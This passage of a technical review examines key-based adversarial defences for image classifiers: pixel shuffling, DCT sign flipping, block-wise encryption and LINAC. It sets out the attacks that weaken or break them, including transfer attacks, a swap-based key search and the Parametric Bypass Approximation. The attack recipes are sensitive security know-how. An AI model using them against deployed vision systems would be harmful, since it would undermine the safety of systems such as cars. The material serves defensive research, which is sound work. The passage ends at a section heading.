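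A transfer attack is a fair test of an attacker without the key. But the column for the undefended classifier shows a direct attack with full access to the weights, so the table compares two attacks as well as two classifiers. The fall from 100% to 9% could be due to the key, or these examples may just transfer poorly to any other network.

### A control without a key

The 2020 paper has the comparison needed to tell these apart. Taran and colleagues trained a second undefended classifier, with the same architecture and data as the attacker's but a different random start, and tested the attacker's images on it. The next table compares the results with those for the shuffled design, again as percentages of images misclassified. The shuffled figures for CIFAR-10 come from the group's repeat of the 2018 design.

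| Test set | Classifier | No attack | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Shuffled with a key | 3.0 | 8.64 | 14.53 | 12.24 |
| MNIST | Second undefended | 0.9 | 6.69 | 14.2 | 4.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Shuffled with a key | 11.5 | 12.12 | 13.48 | 12.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Second undefended | 7.5 | 11.2 | 11.82 | 11.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shuffled with a key | 47.03 | 47.76 | 48.39 | 47.41 |
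| CIFAR-10 | Second undefended | 20.6 | 25.09 | 30.71 | 25.42 |

The classifier with no key and no defence made fewer errors in every column. These are separate experiments, so a difference of about a point means little, but on CIFAR-10 the gap under attack is between 17 and 23 points. Taran and colleagues concluded that the attacks transfer badly "even without any special defense mechanisms". The low error rates of 2018 are therefore not evidence that the key protects the classifier.

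The shuffle may still have weakened the attacks. On CIFAR-10, they added only 0.4 to 1.4 points to the shuffled classifier's error, against 4.5 to 10.1 points for the undefended one. On Fashion-MNIST, they added 0.6 to 2.0 points against 3.7 to 4.3. One would expect this if shuffling makes a convolutional network's gradients differ from the attacker's. But a classifier that is already wrong on nearly half the images has fewer correct answers to lose, and shuffling itself added far more error than it prevented. On MNIST, shuffling did not consistently reduce the error the attacks added.

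The Carlini–Wagner attack transfers badly here largely because of how the testers set it up. Its confidence setting, κ, determines how far the wrong class must lead for the attack to count as successful. The 2020 tests set κ to 0 for the ℓ2 attack, so the resulting images could be barely across the decision boundary of the attacker's own network. A second network with a slightly different boundary will often classify such images correctly. Carlini and Wagner had introduced κ partly for this reason. When they transferred examples from an ordinary network to a distilled one, they had to raise κ to 40 before every example worked. They also argued that any real defence must break transferability, since attackers could otherwise work on an easier model, and recommended testing this with high-confidence examples.

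The 2018 results contain a hint of the same problem. FGSM was the weakest attack on the undefended classifier, but it caused the most errors on the shuffled one, 18% on MNIST and 27.5% on Fashion-MNIST. It changes every pixel by the full amount allowed instead of stopping at the decision boundary. The FGSM tests used a different network architecture from the other tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

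Stronger transfer attacks can get past a keyed shuffle, at least a mild one. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022) used an improved version of PGD to create adversarial examples on an undefended network. These examples had a 99.29% success rate against a network that shuffles pixels within 4 by 4 blocks, and 56% against one that uses 16 by 16 blocks. They had enlarged the CIFAR-10 images sevenfold in each direction, so a 4 by 4 block covers less than one original pixel and shuffling within it hardly changes the picture. Shuffling the whole image would probably resist such an attack better, but with the loss of ordinary accuracy that Taran and colleagues had already measured.

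## Sign flipping in several keyed channels

Shuffling all the pixels in CIFAR-10 images more than doubled the classifier's error even without an attack. In 2019, Taran and colleagues tried a milder transformation, using a secret key to flip the signs of some of each image's high-frequency components. They trained several classifiers, each with its own key, and summed their outputs. With 15 classifiers, the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 19.2%, a little below the 21% of an undefended classifier. On adversarial images that had all fooled the undefended classifier, the error was at most 23.3%. Their control experiments suggest that the key contributes very little to these results.

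### Three groups of defences

Taran and colleagues sorted existing defences into three groups:

- **Defences without a key** include adversarial training, filtering the input, and detecting and rejecting suspicious images.
- **Randomisation and obfuscation** covers gradient masking and fresh randomness, such as added noise or random resizing.
- **Key-based defences** use the same secret in training and in use, as pixel shuffling does.

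They object to defences without a key because the defender has no information advantage over the attacker, but the lack of a secret is not a weakness in itself. Adversarial training has no secret, yet it was one of the few defences whose claimed accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce.

They had two complaints about key-free randomness. First, an attacker can bypass it or account for it when making the perturbation, as the attacks on random resizing confirmed. Second, the defender can train the classifier only for the average draw, so the classifier loses accuracy on individual draws. That loss was small for random resizing and larger for activation pruning.

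The group also criticised earlier key-based designs, including its own, for destroying information that the classifier needs. It used several channels to compensate for this loss. It first tried this with pixel shuffling, giving each classifier a different secret order. Going from one classifier to 25 lowered the CIFAR-10 error on unaltered images from 47.03% to 39%. That was still nearly twice the undefended error, so the group also needed a transformation that destroyed less information.

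### How the design works

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine stripes. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 of them in each colour. Each pattern has a coefficient, whose size gives the pattern's strength and whose sign determines which of its stripes are light and which are dark. The defence works as follows:

1. Apply the DCT to the whole image and divide the coefficients into four 16 by 16 blocks, or bands. One holds the low frequencies, and the other three hold the vertical, horizontal and diagonal detail.
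2. Pick one of the three detail bands and multiply each of its 256 coefficients by a secret +1 or −1. Leave the other bands alone.
3. Apply the inverse DCT to get an image again.
4. Train an ordinary convolutional network on images transformed with this key.
5. Repeat for the other two detail bands, and with more keys for each. Five keys per band give 15 classifiers.
6. Pass each incoming image through every channel, add up the class probabilities, and choose the class with the highest total.

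If W is the DCT, Pⱼᵢ the matrix of signs for key i in band j, and φⱼᵢ the classifier trained with it, the prediction is

predicted class = argmax_c Σⱼ Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(W⁻¹ Pⱼᵢ W x)_c

As with pixel shuffling, the attacker cannot see the keys or the intermediate results. A single flipped image would reveal a key, because the attacker could compare the signs of its coefficients with those of the original image.

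Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2019) introduced the name "key-based diversified aggregation" (KDA) in *Robustification of deep net classifiers by key based diversified aggregation with pre-filtering*. They also put a filter, which uses no key, in front of the channels. The filter compares each pixel with the median of the 3 by 3 square around it and replaces the pixel with the average of the square if the difference exceeds a threshold.

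### Why partial flips keep accuracy

For an image of two pixels, the DCT gives two coefficients, one proportional to the sum of the pixels and one to their difference. If the pixel values are 0.6 and 0.5, flipping the sign of the difference gives 0.5 and 0.6, which is nearly the same image, while flipping the sign of the sum gives −0.5 and −0.6, which is a very different one.

Flipping a coefficient's sign changes the image by twice that coefficient's contribution. Photographs have most of their contrast in the low frequencies, so flipping signs in one detail band adds some patterned distortion but leaves the main shapes in place. Neighbouring pixels also stay next to each other, which a convolutional network needs.

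Taran and colleagues also tried flipping signs across the whole spectrum. They expected this to preserve the local structure that shuffling destroys, but accuracy was very close to that of the shuffled classifiers. The improvement in accuracy therefore comes from leaving the low frequencies untouched, not from the DCT alone. Flipping all three detail bands at once degraded the images more, so each channel flips only one.

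### What the flips leave to the attacker

Each channel randomises the signs of only 256 of the 1,024 coefficients, which also limits how much the key can hide. About half of those 256 draw a +1 and keep their sign, so on average seven-eighths of the coefficients reach the classifier unchanged.

An attacker can exploit this without guessing any key. Suppose that the perturbation δ contains only low-frequency patterns. The sign matrix then has no effect on it, so

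W⁻¹ Pⱼᵢ W (x + δ) = W⁻¹ Pⱼᵢ W x + δ

for every band and every key. The perturbation arrives intact in all 15 channels. The attacker still doesn't know the weights of the 15 networks, but would face the same problem if there were no key. This consequence follows from the algebra, and the Geneva group's experiments did not include such an attack. Their general design also allows the position and size of the bands to be secret, which would make the low-frequency block harder to identify, but they kept both fixed in their main tests.

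As with shuffling, the key cancels for a linear classifier, which would learn the same function under every key. The derivation requires only that the transformation be orthogonal, meaning that its transpose undoes it, and a DCT followed by sign flips and an inverse DCT is orthogonal. Convolutional networks don't have this exact symmetry, so only experiments can show how much their gradients differ between keys.

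### The Carlini–Wagner tests and two controls

The main experiment was a transfer test like the one for pixel shuffling, using Carlini–Wagner examples made on an undefended classifier. Two comparisons in the group's own papers help separate the effect of the key from the effects of other differences between the two systems.

One is the 2020 control by Taran and colleagues, the second undefended classifier, which made fewer errors than the shuffled one. The other is in the 2019 paper. There Taran and colleagues set all the coefficients in a detail band to zero instead of flipping their signs, using one channel for each of the three bands. The bands were fixed, so this version had no secret. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each system got wrong:

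| System | No attack | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's own classifier | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second undefended classifier | 20.6 | 25.09 | 30.71 | 25.42 |
| Three channels, bands set to zero, no key | 21.1 | 23.28 | 27.08 | 23.27 |
| Three channels, secret flips | 21.2 | 22.42 | 25.72 | 22.80 |
| Fifteen channels, secret flips | 19.2 | 20.92 | 23.28 | 20.92 |

Under the ℓ2 attack, error falls by 79 points between the first row and the last. Almost 75 of those come from moving to another network with no defence. Using three channels with missing bands lowers error by another 1.8 points, and replacing the zeros with secret flips lowers it by 0.9. For the other two attacks, the secret flips lower error by 1.4 and 0.5 points. The test used 1,000 images, so a point is about ten images.

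Even this small gain may not be due to secrecy. Taran and colleagues attributed the difference between zeroing and flipping to the information that zeroing destroys. Increasing the number of keyed channels from three to 15 lowered the error under attack by 1.5 to 2.4 points, but it also lowered the error on unaltered images by 2 points, as summing the outputs of several networks usually does.

The table can also be read more favourably to the keyed defence, since the ℓ2 attack added 4.5 points to the error of the second undefended classifier and only 1.7 points to that of the 15 keyed ones. Crediting this difference to the keys would require a test of 15 ordinary networks with different random starts and no keys, which neither paper includes. Training also differed in the 2020 tests, with 50 passes through the data for the undefended classifiers and 100 passes with a different optimiser for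 the keyed ones.

The first two rows show how weakly the attack transfers when its confidence setting κ is 0. *TREND* (2020) found that PGD examples transfer more readily. Raising κ also improves transfer, though perhaps not by much. In tests on 18 ImageNet models, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found only a slight improvement, and the attack still transferred much less well than an iterated version of FGSM.

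Larger perturbations also tend to transfer better. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) measured a correlation above 0.8 between the ℓ2 size of a perturbation and how often it causes a mistake on another model. The Geneva results fit this pattern, since the ℓ0 attack made the largest changes and caused the most errors on CIFAR-10 in every system it was transferred to.

### PGD and one-pixel attacks

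The 2020 paper added a PGD test, but the result was inconclusive because the attack was weak even on undefended networks. PGD raised the error of the attacker's own ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, only from 9.5% to 17.9%, and that of a second undefended ResNet18 from 10.6% to 14.9%. With nine keyed channels, the error rose from 8.1% to 9.7%. Results for VGG16, another standard network, were similar.

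PGD could use the undefended network's weights but added only 8 points of error, so the attack was not working properly. Taran and colleagues report running it with a magnitude of 0.5, a step size of 0.01 and 100 steps. If 0.5 was the perturbation budget, the attack could have turned every image plain grey. But the average perturbation was about as small as in their Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, so PGD seems to have used hardly any of that budget. The keyed channels' low error under this attack is therefore not evidence of robustness.

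The one-pixel attack changes one, three or five pixels and finds them by a trial-and-error search that needs only the classifier's outputs. It was much more damaging to the undefended networks, but had no visible effect on nine keyed channels:

| Network | Pixels changed | Undefended error | Error with nine keyed channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0 | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| VGG16 | 1 | 58.04% | 8.7% |
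| VGG16 | 5 | 79.02% | 9.1% |
| ResNet18 | 0 | 9.5% | 7.8% |
| ResNet18 | 1 | 36.96% | 7.7% |
| ResNet18 | 5 | 59.74% | 7.8% |

The filter is the obvious explanation for these figures, because it replaces any pixel that stands out sharply from its neighbours, and a one-pixel attack works by making a few pixels stand out. Taran and colleagues did not report testing the same filter on an undefended network, so it is unclear whether the keys contributed anything.

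The MNIST results also suggest that the filter helped. Without it, three keyed channels misclassified 19.3% of the ℓ0 examples, more than the 14.2% for the second undefended classifier. In the later tests, which included the filter, they misclassified 7.27%. The ℓ0 attack makes strong changes to a few pixels, much like the one-pixel attack.

In one experiment, the attacker trained a copy of the whole multi-channel system with different keys, made one-pixel adversarial examples on it, and tried them on the defender's system. They raised the error by at most about half a percentage point. An attacker who knows all the copy's keys can compute exact gradients through it, so PGD or Carlini–Wagner examples would have been a much harder test, but the Geneva papers report neither.

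### An independent test with stronger examples

Hu, Nalisnick and Welling (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption*, ran a test of this kind. They re-implemented the 2019 design from the original code. Their attacker has neither the key nor the weights, but trains a copy of the defender's system from a different random seed and follows the copy's gradients. The budget was 8/255, and PGD took 20 steps. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, so higher is better:

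| Defence | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.28% | 47.15% | 7.11% |
| 3 keyed channels | 80.89% | 60.61% | 50.05% |
| 9 keyed channels | 83.34% | 52.34% | 41.09% |
| 15 keyed channels | 83.94% | 50.03% | 39.05% |
| Adversarial training | 84.74% | 72.17% | 70.16% |

With 15 channels, PGD cut accuracy by 45 points, whereas the 2019 Carlini–Wagner examples had cut it by at most 4. Adversarial training, which uses no secret key, did better in every column of the results. Hu and colleagues explain that the sign flips barely alter the images, so the defender's networks are too similar to the attacker's.

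Extra channels also weakened the defence, although the Geneva group had presented them as a source of security. This is probably because adding up 15 channels averages out the peculiarities of each key, which makes the attacker's total more like the defender's even though their keys differ. This is Expectation over Transformation (EOT) with keys in place of random draws, and sign-flip keys have far more in common than whole-image shuffles do.

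The keyed channels still scored 32 to 43 points higher under PGD than the ordinarily trained network. The flips may explain some of this gap, but the networks probably also differed in architecture. The ordinary network was a ResNet-18, while the keyed networks were much less accurate on unaltered images, which suggests that they used the smaller architecture from the original code. Adversarial examples may transfer less well between small networks of that kind, with or without keys.

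Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, which rearranges the pixels with a secret key, removes noise with a network trained for that key, and restores their order before classifying the image. In their tests, accuracy under PGD was 77.87% with the rearrangement and 62.37% without it, so the key added about 15 points. If the attacker had the weights, however, trying a new random key at each PGD step was very effective against one round of rearrangement, so an attacker could again average over a mild key. A second round scrambled the image more thoroughly and stopped this attack but slightly reduced accuracy.

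### How large the secret is

For a 32 by 32 image, each key has 256 signs, which allows 2²⁵⁶ or about 10⁷⁷ combinations. Fifteen independent keys have 3,840 signs in total. An attacker couldn't try every combination, but doesn't need the exact key, unlike with a cipher, where a key with half its bits wrong is useless. A guess with half its signs wrong still handles seven-eighths of the image's coefficients correctly, because the key affects only a quarter of them.

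Taran and colleagues also suggested training more channels than necessary and using another key to choose which ones to add up. This extra secret is much smaller, since there are only 455 ways to choose three channels out of 15, equivalent to a key of less than 9 bits. Random resizing had 12,528 patterns, and attackers easily averaged over those. Choosing channels at random also made the results slightly worse. With three channels, the error under the ℓ0 attack on CIFAR-10 was 27.82%, compared with 24.58% when the three channels always covered all three detail bands.

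They argued that a subset would be hard to attack because no single perturbation could fool all the classifiers. But the attacker only has to change the total, and in the test by Hu and colleagues, the PGD examples did that for more than half of the images that 15 channels had classified correctly.

The group also claimed that the defence demands more computation from an attacker, who has to deal with several channels together, than from the defender, who can train them one at a time. But the defender has to train 15 networks and run them all on each image. An attacker with a copy also trains 15 networks and computes 15 gradients per step, so computation grows at about the same rate for both. Taran and colleagues did not estimate or bound the effort an attacker would need to learn the secret signs or to train a network that bypasses them, leaving this to future work.

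## Block-wise shuffling: a keyed defence broken without its key

In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) scrambled images only within small blocks. This was a compromise between shuffling the whole image, which hides a lot from an attacker but ruins the classifier's accuracy, and flipping a few high-frequency signs, which preserves accuracy but hides little. They reported 92.30% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.48% under PGD, even if the attacker had stolen the classifier's weights. Two years later, another group cut the accuracy of one version of the defence to 0% without using its key.

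### Three ways to scramble a block

The defence cuts an image into square blocks, usually of 4 by 4 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a block is a list of 48 numbers. A secret key decides what happens at each of the 48 positions, and every block in every image gets the same treatment. There are three versions:

- **Pixel shuffling** puts the 48 numbers into a secret order, which also mixes the colours.
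- **Bit flipping** replaces each value v at 24 secret positions with 255 − v, as in a photographic negative.
- **FFX encryption** replaces the values at 24 secret positions using a table, which a standard cipher generates from a password. The table turns each of the 256 brightness levels into a number from 0 to 999, and the defence then rescales the results.

Shuffling a tiny block with the values 10, 60, 200 and 120 might give 200, 10, 120 and 60. Flipping the middle two values of the original block gives 10, 195, 55 and 120. Encrypting those two values instead might give 10, 417, 83 and 120 before rescaling. The levels 60 and 61 look almost identical, but their encrypted values can be hundreds apart.

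The defender trains the network on scrambled images and scrambles each incoming image with the same key. The blocks stay in place, so the large shapes in a picture survive. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) had first tested shuffling alone, in *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 94.08% with 2 by 2 blocks, 91.55% with 4 by 4 blocks and 73.51% with 16 by 16 blocks. When they trained a network on ImageNet with Taran and colleagues' whole-image shuffle, its accuracy was only 9.99%.

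### The attacker and the number of keys

In the main tests, the attacker has the algorithm and the trained weights but not the key. This attacker is stronger than the one Taran and colleagues considered, who could not look inside the system. AprilPyone and Kiya reasoned that the key is not part of the weights, so someone who steals a model does not automatically get it.

They also assumed that the attacker never sees the classifier's output for a correctly scrambled image. That is hard to guarantee if the provider keeps the key, as in their example of a self-driving car, because the system then scrambles whatever anyone shows it. In their black-box tests, the attacker sent queries using the attacker's own key, so the tests did not cover someone who alters a road sign and watches how the car reacts.

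For pixel shuffling with 4 by 4 blocks, the number of possible orders is

48! = 48 × 47 × … × 1 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁶¹,

equivalent to a key of 203 bits. Bit flipping and FFX encryption only need to choose 24 positions out of 48, so they have far fewer keys:

48! / (24! × 24!) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³,

or about 45 bits. This leaves out the FFX password, which they argued makes no difference to the attack.

Even the figure of 10⁶¹ possible orders for shuffling is a maximum, because the key is the seed of a random number generator that produces the order. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of those orders, which is still a lot of keys to try.

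### The reported robustness

The table gives results for 4 by 4 blocks. The PGD columns show how often the attack, with a budget of 8/255 and a guessed key, succeeded on images that the classifier had got right.

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy, no attack | PGD success | ImageNet accuracy, no attack | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.45% | 100% | 73.70% | 100% |
| Pixel shuffling | 91.84% | 3.30% | 72.41% | 5.69% |
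| Bit flipping | 93.41% | 4.64% | 72.63% | 6.56% |
| FFX encryption | 92.30% | 1.96% | 72.18% | 3.77% |

FFX encryption had the best accuracy under attack, at 91.48% on CIFAR-10 and 71.43% on ImageNet. An adversarially trained network had 46.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison. AprilPyone and Kiya wrote that no earlier defence had come so close to the accuracy of an undefended network, with or without an attack.

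The ImageNet figures suggest that the attack had almost no useful gradient information. If PGD turned 3.77% of the correct answers into wrong ones, accuracy should have fallen by 2.7 points, but it fell by only 0.75. The two figures come from different samples of images, which may explain part of the gap. The rest would have to come from images that the classifier got wrong at first and right after the attack, which should almost never happen when an attack has useful gradients.

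The earlier tests of shuffling had a similar oddity. With a very large budget of 32/255, 20 steps of PGD left accuracy at 84.72%. Starting the same attack from a random point reduced accuracy to 66.45%. Doubling the number of steps instead reduced it only to 77.70%. Random noise probably caused much of the drop to 66.45%, though AprilPyone and Kiya did not test noise alone.

### Attacks with guessed keys

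AprilPyone and Kiya knew that many defences had fallen to adaptive attacks, so they designed three of their own:

- **Inversion with a guessed key.** The attacker scrambles an image with the guess, runs PGD on the scrambled image using the stolen weights, and unscrambles the result.
- **Averaging over keys.** The attacker runs EOT over 30 guessed keys.
- **Transfer.** The attacker trains a second network under another key and makes adversarial examples on that.

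They also tried to improve the guess. The simplest way was to draw random keys and test them on one image or on a batch. A more systematic search started from a random key and measured the classifier's accuracy on 128 images. It then tried swapping pairs of entries in the key and kept each swap that raised the accuracy. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
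|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, random key tested on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| PGD, random key tested on a batch | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
| PGD, key improved by swaps | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| Inversion, key improved by swaps | 3.87% | 78.22% | no result |
| Averaging over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Transfer from another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

Inversion has no result for FFX because decrypting a slightly altered value can give any brightness, so the changes were plainly visible.

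The swap search broke bit flipping, a defence with 32 trillion keys, in at most 11,280 trials (ten passes over the 1,128 possible pairs). It worked because a partly correct key is partly useful, so the attacker can use accuracy to find which swaps help. AprilPyone and Kiya replied that this attack needs the weights and works on only one model, since every model has its own key. But their threat model assumes that the attacker has the weights, and an attacker may care about only one model. They also described the inversion attack's success as very low for both shuffling and flipping, which contradicts their own figure of 78.22%.

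Pixel shuffling and FFX encryption withstood all of these attacks, but the attacks were weak because the guessed keys were bad. In *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) tested such classifiers with wrong keys. Averaged over 100 random keys, accuracy was 20.15% for shuffling and 18.45% for FFX, compared with 10% by chance. An attacker using a random key therefore follows the gradients of a classifier that barely works, and averaging over 30 such keys mostly averages noise.

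### Training a way round the key

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, stopped guessing. Their attack, Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), replaces the secret step with a small network that the attacker trains. Let f be the stolen classifier, with its weights fixed, and let h be the small network, with adjustable weights ψ. The attacker looks for

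ψ\* = argmin_ψ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ L(f(h_ψ(x)), y) ],

where D is the public training data. In other words, the attacker looks for the weights that let the stolen classifier label ordinary images correctly. The attack has four steps:

1. Put h in front of the stolen classifier and freeze the classifier's weights.
2. Feed in ordinary labelled images and train h by gradient descent until the pair classifies them well.
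3. Run PGD or any other attack on the pair.
4. Submit the resulting images to the real system, which scrambles them with the secret key.

The third step has exact gradients, because the attacker knows both parts and can backpropagate through them.

Ordinary BPDA would need the key for its forward pass, so PBA uses a substitute in both the forward and backward passes. This approach had badly weakened earlier attacks on thermometer encoding, but PBA reduces the problem by training the substitute until the frozen network works with it.

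Taran and colleagues argued that an attacker who never sees a scrambled image cannot train a bypass. PBA shows that the argument fails once the attacker has the weights. Ordinary images and their labels are enough to train h, because the frozen classifier labels the images correctly only if h turns them into inputs it can use.

In a two-pixel example, the secret key swaps the pixels x₁ and x₂. The stolen classifier receives the swapped pixels as z₁ and z₂ and computes 3z₁ − z₂, where a positive score means "light". The real system's score is therefore 3x₂ − x₁. The attacker doesn't know about the swap and starts with a layer that passes both pixels on unchanged, which gives 3x₁ − x₂. The attacker has two labelled images, a light one (0.2, 0.8) and a dark one (0.8, 0.2). Before the layer is trained, the classifier gets both wrong.

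The attacker now adjusts the layer's four weights to raise the light image's score and lower the dark image's. With a step size of 0.1, each step changes the pair's overall weights on x₁ and x₂ by −0.6 and +0.6. After seven steps, these weights have gone from 3 and −1 to −1.2 and 3.2, close to the real system's −1 and 3, and the pair gets both images right for the first time.

The trained layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (−0.26x₁ + 1.26x₂, 0.42x₁ + 0.58x₂). This isn't the secret swap, which would give (x₂, x₁), but it's good enough for an attack. To make the light image look dark, the attacker brightens x₁ and darkens x₂. Changing each by 0.031 lowers the real score by 0.124. Before training, the attacker would have made the opposite changes and raised the score by 0.124.

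### The attack on pixel shuffling

Rusu and colleagues built their own version of pixel shuffling with 4 by 4 blocks on CIFAR-10. They used a larger network and better data augmentation than the original, and reached 97.03% accuracy on unattacked images.

Their bypass was a single linear layer that exploited the block structure. Any reordering of 48 numbers is a linear operation, so a 48 by 48 table of weights (2,304 in all) can represent every possible key exactly. The layer initially passed images through unchanged. This is a better starting point than a random key, judging by the overview by Kiya and colleagues, in which a shuffling classifier classified 27.77% of unscrambled images correctly. Training took 300 passes through the data.

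The table shows the defended network's accuracy under four attacks: AutoAttack, PGD, a version of PGD that aims at several wrong labels in turn, and Square Attack. In the last two columns, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

| Where the attacker made the images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | All four, 8/255 | All four, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
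| Ordinary network | 85.78% | 69.17% | 60.65% | 90.41% |
| Network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 69.09% | 39.05% | 30.61% | 85.29% |
| Network adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 73.86% | 31.19% | 21.17% | 69.00% |
| PBA pair | 0.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

PBA broke the defence completely under both budgets. An attacker who ignored the key and transferred adversarial examples from a public, adversarially trained network also cut accuracy to 21.17% in the ℓ∞ test. AprilPyone and Kiya had tested transfer only from a network with a different key, and that attack succeeded about 5% of the time. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the networks differ, but the original tests clearly missed a simple and much stronger attack. For the smaller ℓ2 changes, transfer left accuracy at 69%, which alone would have made the defence look fairly strong, and only PBA broke it completely.

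Rusu and colleagues did not test bit flipping, FFX encryption, other block sizes or ImageNet. Bit flipping would probably fail as well, because a linear layer with a constant term can represent the replacement of v with 255 − v exactly, and the swap search had already broken it. FFX encryption is harder to judge. No linear layer can reproduce a table that sends neighbouring brightness levels to unrelated numbers. A bypass might still get good accuracy through the 24 values that FFX leaves unchanged, but the real system would turn small changes at the other 24 positions into large, unpredictable ones. PBA was only partly successful against LINAC, whose secret step is also far from linear.

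### Why the number of keys did not matter

Counting keys is a sensible way to judge a good cipher because no method is much faster than trying them. PBA is much faster against pixel shuffling because it can improve the bypass layer a little at a time, using the loss to check whether each change helped. Training the layer meant processing about 15 million images (300 passes through 50,000), a routine job compared with trying 10⁶¹ possible orders. Rusu and colleagues did not report how close the trained layer came to the secret order, but the attack doesn't depend on this because the attacker only needs a direction in which to change the image.

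Results that AprilPyone and Kiya had published themselves already showed that more keys need not mean more security. Larger blocks have more positions and so more keys, but they made bit flipping much weaker against PGD with a guessed key:

| Block size | Possible keys for bit flipping | PGD success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 924 | 9.62% |
| 4 by 4 | 3 × 10¹³ | 4.64% |
| 8 by 8 | 4 × 10⁵⁶ | 84.34% |
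| 16 by 16 | 4 × 10²²⁹ | 98.98% |

They did not explain the jump. A likely reason is that a convolutional network cannot easily learn a separate rule for each of the 768 positions in a large block, so it learns to recognise objects whichever values are flipped. A wrong key then works nearly as well as the right one. Kiya and colleagues describe a related privacy scheme that flips individual pixels and lets users train and test a network under different keys. Being able to use different keys is convenient for privacy, but it defeats a defence that relies on the key.

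The design at the other end of the table has only 924 keys, so an attacker with the weights could try them all. A large number of keys is therefore necessary for security, but not sufficient.

### Repairs that hide more of the model

AprilPyone, now publishing as MaungMaung, accepted the criticism in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023). The three cited Rusu and colleagues' attack and wrote that carefully designed adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier defence. They also re-tested that defence on ImageNet under its original threat model, where it kept 66.95% accuracy against adversarial images made on an undefended network but only 10.06% in the guessed-key test.

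The repair starts from a public, pre-trained ImageNet network. Its first layer, the patch embedding, turns each 7 by 7 patch of the image into a list of features, and its last layer, the classifier head, turns features into class scores. The defender retrains only these two layers on images shuffled in 7 by 7 blocks, and keeps both layers secret along with the key. The original PBA can no longer be applied, because it needs the weights of every layer after the shuffle.

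This makes the attacker weaker than in 2020, and the secret layers rather than the key now do the work. The patch embedding multiplies each patch x by a table of weights E. With the shuffle P in front, the result is

E(Px) = (EP)x,

which is what an unkeyed network with the embedding EP would compute. The key therefore adds nothing to the finished classifier that a secret first layer could not provide alone. It can only affect where retraining starts and so which layer the defender ends up with. This follows from the algebra when blocks and patches have the same size, as they do here.

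Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.15% to 71.98%. With perturbations of up to 4/255, accuracy was 64.74% against AutoAttack images made on the public network and 70.65% against images made on a copy retrained with a guessed key. Choosing at random from five secret sets of layers for each image made little difference to these figures. When the attacker also prepared five sets and averaged over them, the attack succeeded on 14.77% of images, up from 8.46% with one set.

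In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining all of a larger pre-trained network, a vision transformer, on shuffled images. They also tried LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. "Guessed key" below means that the attacker retrained the public network in the same way under another key.

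| Retraining | Block size | No attack | Images from the public network | Images from a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4 by 4 | 83.40% | 78.76% | 81.45% |
| Full | 16 by 16 | 82.02% | 78.69% | 79.58% |
| LoRA | 4 by 4 | 81.12% | 78.44% | 51.56% |
| LoRA | 8 by 8 | 79.94% | 78.69% | 7.62% |
| LoRA | 16 by 16 | 79.71% | 78.96% | 0.73% |

With LoRA, having more possible keys again went with less security. The values in a 16 by 16 block can be shuffled in about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ ways, yet adversarial examples made under one key almost always fooled a network that used a different key. MaungMaung and colleagues suspected that LoRA's changes to the patch embedding do not fully capture the shuffle, and left the problem to future work.

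The fully retrained networks did much better, but the tests are not conclusive. Both papers relied on AutoAttack. When Rusu and colleagues transferred four attacks from an ordinary network, AutoAttack was the least effective, leaving 85.78% accuracy, while PGD left 69.17%. Neither paper includes a control, such as the same transformer retrained on unshuffled images, so their results don't show how much of the resistance comes from the key and how much from retraining.

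Neither paper includes a test against PBA. This matters most for the second, whose defence is meant for phones and cars that each carry a model with its own key. MaungMaung and colleagues accept that an attacker may reverse-engineer one device, and argue that the resulting adversarial examples will not work on the others. But the weights are easiest to steal from a device the attacker holds, and with them the attacker can try PBA even if the key stays locked in a separate chip.

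## LINAC: a secret seed inside an image encoder

Rusu and colleagues broke block-wise shuffling without its key, and in the same paper proposed their own keyed defence, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC), which they could only partly break. LINAC uses the key to control a slow encoding process that turns each image into the classifier's input, rather than to rearrange pixels. Their best approach to attacking LINAC without the key left it with 35.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and 61.23% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The same approach had left shuffling with 0% under both. They claim that LINAC hinders attacks, but explicitly do not claim that the classifier is robust.

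### An image stored as a network

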